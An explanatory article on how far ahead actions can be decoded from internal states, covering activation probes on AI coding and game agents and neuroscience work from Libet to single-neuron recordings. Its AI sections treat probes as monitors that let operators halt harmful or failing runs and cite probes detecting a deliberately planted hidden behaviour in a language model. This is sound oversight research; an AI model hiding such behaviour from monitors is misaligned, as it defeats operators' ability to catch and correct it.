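# How far ahead an AI agent's future actions can be decoded from its internal state

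## What does it mean to decode an AI agent's future action?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, checking the result and acting again. Most current agents run on a neural network, which computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before each action. Decoding a future action means training a second, much smaller program to predict from these activations what the agent will do several steps later. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers first tried it on brain recordings.

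Predicting an agent's actions a few steps ahead could let an operator stop a harmful one before it happens. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to run a red light. A developer debugging a failed run could also look for the step at which failure became likely. Stopping runs that are likely to fail saves money too. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saved up to 60.2% of the text an agent generates by aborting runs whose internal state suggested they would fail, with a target of keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. Monitoring activations takes little compute, whereas a second model that reads the agent's text can add a good deal of delay and computation, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

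### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and the pattern is typical. Ordinary software around the language model combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one long text. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

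Each pass through the loop is a step, and a single request can take hundreds of steps. An agent that plays a board game goes through the same loop, but its input is a board position instead of text, and its output is a move instead of a command.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

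h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate, where whatever one layer adds stays until a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and starts again.

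That makes the residual stream the obvious place to look for signs of what an agent will do. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Information such as "about to run the tests" usually lies along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many of these numbers rather than a single number. To decode it, researchers have to find the weights.

### How to make a probe

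A probe is a small decoder that learns those weights from examples. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, provide a clear case. They ran two open-weight models on 1,231 real software-engineering tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, and collected 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. Their procedure went like this:

1. Record the state. At every fifth token the agent generated, they saved the residual-stream vector h_t (2,048 numbers) at five depths in the network.
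2. Attach a label from the future. For a horizon of k steps, the label is a fact about step t+k, for instance whether the program then passes its tests.
3. Fit the weights. The probe computes 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h_t + b))), a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the result is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The agent's own network does not change.
4. Start afresh for each k. The probe for 10 steps ahead shares nothing with the probe for 11. They swept k from 0 to 50.
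5. Test on new tasks. All runs on one task went to the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe could recognise the task and recall how it usually turns out.

As a control, they also trained the probes on shuffled labels, and performance fell to the level of guessing. To score every k on the same set of positions, they dropped the last 50 steps of each run. This removed the shortest runs entirely, nearly half of the total, so the results cover only the longer runs.

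In general, the target is P(a_(t+k) | h_t), the probability of each possible action k steps from now, given the state recorded now. It has to be a probability because most language agents choose their words partly at random, so the same h_t can lead to different actions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) estimates such a probability with a probe that reads activations at the end of each sentence of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) and predicts how likely a given behaviour is in the final output.

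A horizon curve plots the probe's score against k, the look-ahead distance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the same method on plain text, with one probe for each layer and look-ahead distance, but it measures k in tokens. Silva and colleagues measure k in steps, and the medians from their coding runs work out at about 700 tokens per step. "25 ahead" can therefore mean 25 tokens or 25 steps, which is roughly 17,500 tokens.

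### One agent, several horizons

"What the agent will do" covers at least four targets. When a coding agent has just received a bug report, its next action is easy to guess, since it will probably open a file. Its exact next ten commands are nearly impossible to guess. It will almost certainly run the tests at some point within ten steps. Whether it will eventually fix the bug depends a lot on how hard the bug is, which may be fairly clear from the start. All four predictions use the same internal state h_t, but there is no reason to expect their accuracy to drop at the same number of steps ahead.

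Decoding accuracy falls fastest for exact sequences of actions, because one wrong action makes the whole prediction wrong. A decoder that is right 90% of the time on each action, with independent errors, gets five in a row right 59% of the time and ten in a row 35%. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measured this drop in a language model that moves through small mazes in four directions. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases, against 25% for random guessing. The best accuracy for the first five moves together was 7.3%, about 75 times the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing.

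Predicting whether an event will happen within k steps is different, because the window grows with k. The chance that the agent runs the tests within 20 steps can't be lower than the chance that it does so within 10. A decoder can therefore look good at long range simply because the event is almost certain to happen within the window.

Chung and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on the same agents in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They tried to predict an agent's exact next five actions and, separately, whether it would step on a randomly chosen tile within five steps. MuZero explicitly simulates future moves before choosing one. With only the board and the current action, 40% of the five-action predictions for MuZero were fully correct, a much more demanding baseline than random guessing. Adding the simulated moves raised this to 87%. Two other agents, DRC and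 IMPALA, do no explicit simulation. Their hidden activations moderately improved predictions of the five actions but did not improve predictions about the tile. The tile did not affect reward, so these networks probably never encoded it.

An agent's final outcome can be decoded from its first step, even though it is the furthest event to predict. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, agents had up to 20 rounds to craft an item in a text game or up to 10 to buy a product in a simulated shop. In most settings, a linear probe on first-round activations gave a useful forecast of failure. Some of that predictive power may come from differences in task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much remains when successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task are compared.

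In the coding study, probes predict a property of the program k steps later, and the label for that property stays the same until the agent next edits the program. Runs have a median of two edits, so the program k steps later is often identical to the current one. A probe can therefore be correct at k = 10 without predicting the effect of any future edit.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four equally common actions, the chance level is 25%. If the agent moves right 70% of the time, a predictor that always answers "right" is 70% accurate without using any information about the agent's internal state.

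AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the decoder gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores five moments in an agent's runs to predict whether the agent will delete a file within five steps. The two moments that were followed by a deletion scored 0.8 and 0.4, and the other three scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each deletion with each non-deletion gives six pairs. The deletion has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, three of the five yes-or-no predictions are right, an accuracy of 60%, which is the same as a probe that always predicts "no" would get.

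Silva and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. On SWE-Bench-Verified, more than 92% of the labels for "does the program parse?" were positive, so always answering "yes" would have been more than 92% accurate. The AUC they measured, however, stayed below 0.60.

How far ahead an action counts as decodable depends on the AUC required. The paper counts any AUC above chance and reports a horizon of about 25 steps. For Laguna-XS.2, one of the two models, the AUC for whether the program passes all its tests starts at about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It falls to roughly 0.55 and 0.65 by k = 25, and to about 0.52 and 0.60 by k = 50. Requiring an AUC of 0.70 would give a shorter horizon from the same curves.

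An AUC of 0.55 is only slightly better than chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moments lead to a harmful action, and the probe's scores for harmful and harmless moments form two bell curves of equal width. If the alarm is set to go off for 10% of the harmless moments, a probe with an AUC of 0.55 catches about 13 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 90 false alarms. Flagging moments at random would catch 10 with the same number of false alarms. A probe with an AUC of 0.82 would catch about 50. A dataset with millions of recorded vectors can establish that an AUC of 0.55 is better than chance, but it would still be foolish to halt any particular run because of such a weak signal.

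### Present, readable, used

People discussing probes tend to conflate three claims: that the activations contain information about the agent's future action, that a simple probe can read this information, and that the agent uses it.

If a probe succeeds on new tasks, with a shuffled-label control, that is good evidence that the model's activations contain the information. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple for the form the information takes. When Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct an 11×11 maze from the model's activations, a linear probe got 39.1% of the cells right and a small neural network got 75.7%. The choice of label can matter just as much. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for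 "black or white" reached only 62–75%, while those for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

A more powerful decoder isn't always better, however, because it may work out the answer itself. If a flexible enough decoder is given the layout of a maze, it may solve the maze, and the predicted path is then the decoder's own. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with a control task in which the labels are random. The gap between real and control accuracy, called selectivity, shows how much of the score comes from the representation. As a related precaution, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders of three sizes. The largest did not consistently perform best, which is some evidence that the decoders were not solving the mazes.

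The third claim, that the model uses the information a probe finds, needs a separate test. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed this. Testing it requires a causal intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and observing how the model behaves. One method removes the direction w that the probe found, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the model acts differently. Another copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into another. Neither method is conclusive. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if it changes, the edit may have damaged more than its target.

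A probe's success at reading information from a model's internal state does not reliably show whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering them flipped the answer, although probes could read little from them. Similarly, when Arghal and colleagues changed a single layer at the tokens their probes had read, their maze agent's moves did not change.

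Someone who only wants an alarm does not need the third claim. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour in a language model with an AUC above 0.99, and a detector that accurate is useful whether or not the model uses the signal. We need the intervention to say that an agent has a plan, meaning an internal representation of later actions that it uses to choose what to do. Silva and colleagues did not intervene, and they limit their claim to what the residual stream represents.

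## How early can an action be read from a brain?

An action is easiest to predict when an animal already knows it must make it but has to wait. Neuroscientists create this situation with the delayed-reach task. In a typical trial, a monkey touches the centre of a screen and a target appears in one of eight positions around it. The monkey must then keep still, often for half a second to a second, until a signal allows it to reach. Meanwhile, electrodes record from neurons in the motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, and in the premotor cortex just in front of it.

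Many of these neurons change their firing rate soon after the target appears, well before any muscle contracts. One neuron might fire fast before reaches to the right and slowly before reaches to the left. The rates also vary with how quickly the monkey will move its arm, so a decoder trained on firing rates from the waiting period can predict the direction and speed of the reach. Neuroscientists call this early firing preparatory activity.

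In the delayed-reach task, the horizon depends mostly on how long the experimenter makes the monkey wait. If the wait is a second, the direction of the reach is readable for most of that second. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compares reaches that monkeys made on a signal, at a moment of their own choosing, and almost automatically. Preparatory activity came first in all three cases. Before the almost automatic reaches, though, it led the movement activity by only a few tens of milliseconds, so the brain can evidently prepare a reach very fast.

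### Preparing a movement without making it

Motor and premotor cortex both connect to the spinal cord, so it is odd that they can be this active while the arm stays still. The traditional explanation was that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to trigger the muscles. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010) questioned this explanation in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed instead that different neurons' effects on the muscles cancel out during preparation.

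Two neurons and one muscle are enough to show how this works. Let n₁ and n₂ be the changes in the neurons' firing rates from rest, and suppose the muscle receives their sum:

d = n₁ + n₂

To prepare a reach to the right, the first neuron speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the second slows down by 10. To prepare a reach to the left, they do the opposite. In both cases d = 0 and the muscle does nothing, but anyone recording the neurons can easily tell the two states apart. The difference n₁ − n₂ is an output-null dimension, meaning a combination of firing rates that can change without affecting the muscles. The sum n₁ + n₂ is output-potent, because any change in it reaches the muscle. With N neurons and M muscles the equation becomes d = Wn, where W is an M × N table of weights, and at least N − M dimensions are output-null. The motor cortex has far more neurons than the arm has muscles,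 so many dimensions can carry preparation without moving the arm.

A decoder fitted to recordings of movement can therefore fail during the wait. Suppose both neurons fire faster during a reach to the right and more slowly during a reach to the left. The decoder will learn to add n₁ and n₂. During the wait, that sum is zero whichever way the monkey is about to reach, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the brain had not yet settled on a direction. A decoder fitted to the waiting period would learn to subtract one from the other, and would get every trial right.

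In real motor cortex, the separation goes further than the muscles require. According to earlier work summarised in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, activity before and after the start of a movement occupies two sets of dimensions at right angles to each other. A fairly simple linear formula can still predict the movement pattern from the preparatory one. One explanation is that preparation sets the starting state from which the movement activity unfolds. The comparison of three kinds of reach supports this, since each direction had a similar preparatory state in all three.

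It is less clear how widely the output-null account applies. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that the account appears to contradict some earlier recordings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied an area of monkey cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the upcoming eye movement, which they count as evidence against the output-null account. They propose that this area controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so it can be active without moving the eyes as long as nothing on the screen moves.

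Decoders fitted to movement can sometimes decode preparation too. *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales* describes a model trained on people who repeatedly made or imagined a movement. The model could also decode what people were preparing to do when a cue told them the action in advance and they had to wait. It seems to have detected which side of the body would move, which is a coarser distinction than telling eight reach directions apart.

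The safest approach is to train a separate decoder for each distance from the action, as Silva and colleagues did with their coding agents. A probe trained on an agent's current action may miss information about a later one because that information lies along a different direction in the agent's internal state.

### Libet's clock

In a delayed-reach task the experimenter picks the action, so brain activity during the wait could hardly come before the choice. It is harder to predict an action when people choose both what to do and when to do it. The first evidence that this might be possible was the readiness potential, which Kornhuber and Deecke discovered in the 1960s. It is a slow build-up of voltage on the scalp before a voluntary movement, recorded with electrodes on the head (electroencephalography, or EEG).

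Benjamin Libet and colleagues used the readiness potential in 1983 to compare the timing of brain activity with the timing of conscious intention. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes the experiment. Participants watched a large clock and moved their right wrist whenever they liked. Afterwards they reported what the clock had shown when they first felt they had decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, and a recording of muscle activity showed when the movement began.

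When participants had not planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. They became aware of their intention about 350 milliseconds later, roughly 200 milliseconds before the wrist moved. When they had planned ahead, the potential began about 1,000 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, but he thought people still had time to veto it. Researchers have since disputed whether the early part of the signal has anything to do with a decision.

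Libet's 550 milliseconds is how long before a movement the average readiness potential starts to rise, not how far ahead a decoder can predict the movement. The potential is only a few millionths of a volt, and researchers normally have to average many movements to see it. The experiment didn't involve predicting a movement from the signal in a single trial. All the movements were also the same, so there was no choice of action to predict.

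Haggard and Eimer later added such a choice by letting people move their left or right index finger. They measured the ordinary readiness potential and a second signal, the lateralised readiness potential, which differs between the two sides of the head depending on which hand moves. In Lavazza's account, the lateralised signal came earlier on trials where people became aware of their intention earlier. The ordinary readiness potential tended to come later on those trials, so Haggard and Eimer ruled it out as the cause of awareness.

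### A choice between two buttons

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported that an action could be read much earlier. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided.

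Soon and colleagues tested 36 people beforehand and scanned 14 who split their presses fairly evenly between the two buttons without being asked to. Asking for an even split would have encouraged people to keep count and plan ahead. The researchers analysed 12 of the 14, excluding one who favoured the right button in the scanner and another whose presses often did not seem spontaneous. On average, people pressed 21.6 seconds into a trial. In about nine trials out of ten, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

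For each small sphere of brain tissue and each moment before or after the decision, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate left from right choices on nine of a participant's ten scanning runs and tested it on the tenth. Activity in two regions predicted the choice ahead of time: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area of parietal cortex near the midline. In the frontopolar cortex, the information was present 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, so the underlying activity may have occurred up to 10 seconds before. Left and right choices differed only in the fine pattern of activity in these regions, and overall activity there did not rise during this time.

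The prediction was also quite weak. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy at 55–60%, where guessing would give 50%. This must be partly because fMRI is imprecise. In a control experiment, a cue told people when to choose a hand, and they then had to remember their choice until it was time to respond. They already knew which hand they had chosen during that delay, but the decoder, using activity in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, identified it only 67.3% of the time.

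A prediction that is right 60% of the time doesn't show whether the person has decided yet. The Max Planck Society's press release *Unconscious decisions in the brain* (2008) says the final decision might still be reversible when the prediction is made, and quotes John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, as saying this needed further investigation.

*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner. It took sharper images, every 1.5 seconds instead of every 2, but could cover only the frontopolar cortex. The researchers scanned 12 people and analysed 11. The earliest successful decoding was about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, close to the original result, but the region was on the left side of the brain instead of the right. The highest accuracy, 57%, came from the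 image just before the decision, not the one 7.5 seconds earlier.

Participants pressed a button about 11 times per five-minute run. For each moment before the decision, the analysis combined the brain activity for all the left presses in a run into one pattern and for all the right presses into another, so each pattern rested on five or six presses. Ten runs gave 20 patterns per person, so 57% accuracy means 11 or 12 correct out of 20, where guessing would get 10. Predicting one upcoming press from one reading would presumably be harder, because combining several presses removes a lot of noise.

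Bode and colleagues found that the patterns became more informative as the decision approached, and more similar from one image to the next. After the decision, they could no longer detect information about the choice in the frontopolar cortex. When asked what they had been thinking about, some participants mentioned the letters or their daily lives, but none reported thinking about the upcoming choice.

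### Adding or subtracting

Pressing a button requires a particular finger, so a decoder might be picking up early preparation of the hand. Mental arithmetic avoids this problem. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* (Funahashi, 2017) describes an early experiment of this kind by Haynes and colleagues. When the word "select" appeared, participants privately chose whether to add or subtract. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, they saw two numbers, and then four possible answers in random positions. They couldn't prepare a hand movement during the delay because they didn't yet know where the right answer would be. Haynes and colleagues could still read the choice from the front of the brain.

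In that experiment, people had already made their choice when the delay began. *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), by Soon and colleagues, tested whether a spontaneous choice could be predicted before it was made. Four seconds before participants reported choosing, activity in medial prefrontal and parietal cortex predicted whether they would add or subtract. Accuracy was again low, at about 60% for this study and both button studies, according to *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, a dissertation covering all three. The result makes it less likely that early decoding depends on preparing a hand movement, but the choice could not be predicted as far ahead as in the button studies.

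### Recording from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain make much higher accuracy possible. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 patients with severe epilepsy. Of these neurons, 760 were in the medial frontal lobe, the inner surface of the front of the brain, which includes the supplementary motor area. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes to find where the seizures began, so medical need determined which areas the researchers could record.

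The task was close to Libet's. Patients watched a clock hand that took about 2.6 seconds to go round, waited for at least one full turn, and pressed a key with the right index finger whenever they felt like it. They then reported when they had first felt the urge to press it. On average, they placed the urge 193 milliseconds before the key press, much as in Libet's experiment.

In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, 128 of the 760 medial frontal neurons (17%) fired at a different rate from their baseline. In the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, only 8% did. Some frontal neurons fired faster and others slower, and more of them changed their rate as the urge approached. A classifier then had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from baseline activity 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it. With 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, it was more than 80% accurate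 700 milliseconds before the urge. With 512 neurons from the whole medial frontal lobe, it was more than 70% accurate at 1,000 milliseconds and nearly 90% at 500.

However, no patient had 512 electrodes' worth of neurons. Fried and colleagues pooled neurons from different people as if they had recorded them all at once, which assumes that the neurons vary independently. In one session they recorded 37 neurons simultaneously, and the accuracy at 500 milliseconds was 73%, compared with almost 60% for the best single neuron in that session. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the number of neurons, and the 73% figure better indicates what this kind of electrode implant could achieve in one person.

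### Long horizons, low accuracy

The table gives the horizon as the time before the person's reported decision or urge. The action itself followed, usually less than a second later.

| Study | Signal | What the decoder predicted | Horizon | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | fMRI, frontopolar cortex | Left or right button | 7 s | 55–60% | 50% |
| Soon and colleagues | fMRI, supplementary motor areas | Which of six time windows holds the decision | 5 s | Above chance | 16.7% |
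| Bode and colleagues | fMRI, frontopolar cortex | Left or right button | 7.5 s at the earliest | Above chance, rising to 57% just before the decision | 50% |
| *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* | fMRI, medial prefrontal and parietal cortex | Add or subtract | 4 s | About 60% | 50% |
| Fried and colleagues | 256 pooled neurons, supplementary motor area | Whether the urge is near, compared with baseline | 0.7 s | Over 80% | 50% |
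| Fried and colleagues | 512 pooled neurons, medial frontal lobe | Whether the urge is near, compared with baseline | 0.5 s | Nearly 90% | 50% |

Decoders that predict an action furthest in advance are only modestly more accurate than chance. They fall even further behind more accurate decoders when measured by the information they provide. Predicting with certainty which of two equally likely options will be chosen takes one bit of information. A decoder that is right 60% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, provides about 0.03 bits, and one that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53.

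The recording method and the question being tested change along with the distance in these rows, so they can't be read as a single curve falling from 90% at half a second to about 57% at seven seconds. fMRI can't resolve events half a second apart, and Fried and colleagues used a baseline that began only 2.5 seconds before the urge, so their main test could not have found a horizon of seven seconds. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* similarly contrasts EEG and single neurons, which predict actions up to about a second ahead, with fMRI, which predicts them several seconds ahead at about 60% accuracy. It also notes that most of these choices were arbitrary and had no consequences for the person making them. Animal recordings suggest that long horizons are not unique to fMRI. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated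 actions in mice*, report prediction several seconds before movement.

### When and which

Fried and colleagues got their high accuracy by predicting when an action would come. In the main experiment the patients always used the same finger, so there was no alternative action to predict. The researchers used a classifier to find the moment of the urge in each trial. It detected an urge in 98% of trials, and its estimates were early by 152 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds.

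Three more patients could choose which hand to use. A classifier trained to detect the urge on right-hand trials also worked on left-hand trials, and vice versa, so part of the signal indicates an upcoming movement with either hand. A separate classifier predicted which hand the patient would use well above chance, but it gave very different weights to the same neurons. These results come from only 83 neurons in three people.

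The fMRI results show a similar difference between predicting which button people would press and predicting when they would decide. The frontopolar cortex held some information about the choice of button seven seconds before the decision, but it held information about the timing only just before the decision. Activity in the supplementary motor areas predicted the timing from 5 seconds ahead.

This limits the practical use of the seven-second result. The researchers knew when each press had happened, so they could go back and select the image from seven seconds earlier. Someone watching the scanner live would not know that a press was seven seconds away, and could not work it out from activity in the frontopolar cortex. They could make a weak prediction of left or right, but would not know whether the seven-second decoder was the right one to use. Silva and colleagues' probes do not have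 this problem, because they predict forward from the moment of recording.

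## What did the early brain signals turn out to measure?

A decoder can predict a button press without detecting a decision to press the button. In the fMRI studies, it might have picked up a trace of the previous press, which would help predict the next one because people are bad at choosing randomly. The readiness potential could be a build-up that makes a movement more likely but often doesn't lead to one. Researchers have tested both ideas, and have also checked whether the readiness potential comes before choices that matter and whether people can still stop a movement after it has begun.

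### Predicting a choice from the last one

When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch 50% of the time. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, illustrate this with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S A A A S A S A S S

A and S each appear five times in the sequence, but an S follows three of the five As, and an A follows three of the four Ss that come before the final choice. Someone who always predicts a switch therefore correctly predicts six of the nine choices after the first. If they guess the first choice by coin toss, their average accuracy across all ten is 65%.

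Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the two-button task without a scanner. They had 20 students make 32 presses each and used a linear classifier to predict each press from the one before. For the 12 students who met the original study's criterion of a fairly even split between left and right, the classifier was right 61.6% of the time, about as often as the fMRI decoders. For all 19 students with usable data, accuracy was 55.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. The criterion may explain some of this gap, since people who keep switching are predictable and also end up with a nearly even split. In a second experiment, on choosing whether to add or subtract, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

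The fMRI researchers had analyzed equal numbers of left and right presses, but this does not balance the presses that came before. If someone presses right 20 times out of 32, with no other pattern, then even in a balanced sample most presses will follow a right press. Most left presses in the sample are therefore switches, and most right presses are repeats. A decoder that detected only an intention to switch could predict left or right better than chance.

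In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), a group that included several of the original researchers, released the choices people had made in the scanner. The previous choice predicted the next with 64% accuracy in the button study and 62% in the arithmetic study. In the button study, 11 of the 12 participants switched more often than they repeated. The choices were still close to random, with about 0.95 bits of uncertainty each, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing these accuracies directly with the fMRI results, because each fMRI pattern combined several presses.

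A year later the same group tested the objection on the brain data. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, reasoned that if the decoder was reading a leftover trace, it should identify the previous choice much better than the next one. A short calculation shows how much better. Suppose people switch 65% of the time, and a decoder reads the previous press correctly with probability q and then bets on a switch. Its accuracy for the next press is

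0.65q + 0.35(1 − q)

To reach 60%, q has to be about 0.83. But when the researchers trained their decoder to identify the previous choice instead of the next one, they found no information about it in either study, and accuracy was significantly higher for the next choice. In the original data, accuracy had also risen with time since the previous press, whereas a trace left by that press should fade.

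This is good evidence against a simple carry-over, and Lages and Jaworska had already said that their results were not enough to dismiss the fMRI findings. But it doesn't show that the choices were independent of earlier ones, and Soon and colleagues accept that the brain activity in one trial must influence the next somehow. Lages and colleagues had recommended a stricter check, running the decoder separately on the trials that follow each type of choice. The reply did not include this check, so we don't know how much brain activity would add to a prediction based on the earlier choices.

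### Looking back from movements that happened

Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the brain activity that came before it. The average therefore leaves out any similar build-up that ended without a movement.

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 one-second stretches, 50 of which end in a movement. A build-up appears in 45 of those 50, and also in 190 of the other 950. Averaging the signal before each movement will show a clear build-up, because 90% of the movements had one. But someone watching the signal live would see 235 build-ups, and only 45 of them (19%) would be followed by a movement.

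Classifiers can go wrong for a similar reason. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated random decisions between two equivalent options, using a signal with no information about which option would win. When they lined up the trials by the moment of decision, standard machine-learning methods classified the trials better than chance long before that moment.

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that this kind of selection produces the readiness potential. In their model, a single quantity x stands for how close the motor system is to starting a movement. It changes over time like this:

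change in x per second = I − kx + noise

The constant push, I, comes from the person's general intention to move at some point soon. The leak, kx, pulls x down more strongly the higher x gets. The movement starts when x crosses a threshold.

For example, if I = 0.1, k = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, the push and the leak cancel out at x = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Without noise, x would settle there and the person would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.2 until it happens to reach 0.3, so the timing of the movement depends on the noise, even though the person moves because of the intention.

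The gradual rise appears because x has a memory. Each random nudge leaks away slowly, so x is usually close to where it was a moment ago. If we pick out all the moments when x is at 0.3 and look back t seconds, its average value is

0.2 + 0.1e^(−0.5t)

This gives 0.22 three seconds earlier, 0.24 two seconds earlier and 0.26 one second earlier. The average climbs smoothly for several seconds, although no decision has taken place. At 0.26 the leak is stronger than the push, so x tends to fall back. The model counts only the first time x reaches the threshold in each trial, which changes the exact curve but not the gradual climb.

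To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do a version of Libet's task. They set the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the simulated build-up closely matched the average readiness potential of the 14 people who showed one, from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). On this account, the brain commits to moving when the signal crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People report feeling the urge to move at close to the same time, so the account removes Libet's long gap between the brain's commitment to move and the person's awareness of it.

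Unlike the traditional view, the model also predicts that people should react faster to a sudden signal when their motor system happens to have drifted close to the threshold. To test this, the researchers interrupted some trials at a random time with a click that meant "press now". In the half-second before the click, the voltage was already more negative in the trials with the fastest third of responses than in those with the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they did not know when it would come. They said "coincidence" if they had been about to move anyway, and the researchers dropped those trials, about 4% of the total. If readiness simply grew while people waited, the fast responses would have been concentrated late in the trials, but they were not.

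Schurger and colleagues argue that the same selection affects recordings from single neurons. Fried and colleagues took their baseline from earlier in the same trial, and a slowly drifting signal tends to differ from such a baseline anyway. Lavazza points out that the readiness potential would still have some predictive value under the model, because it comes before the action. But Schurger and colleagues expect false alarms to limit any device built to detect an intention to move from slow signals like this one.

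### Is it only noise?

The 2012 study showed that random fluctuations could produce the readiness potential, but the paper states that this does not prove they do. Some later results suggest that the brain is doing something more specific. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues had people wait for a visual target, a dull task they could skip whenever they liked. In other blocks, the researchers told them when to skip. EEG recordings became more alike from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips than before the instructed ones, which would make sense if people prepare their own actions in a fairly consistent way.

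If the model is right, build-ups that lead to nothing should be common. Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard searched EEG recordings for build-ups and found convincing examples only immediately before voluntary actions. The science blogger Neuroskeptic was not fully persuaded in *The Ghost of Libet Returns* (2019). The search used the average readiness potential as a template, and even genuine readiness potentials matched it only slightly better than the rest of the recording did, so the search could easily have missed build-ups at other times.

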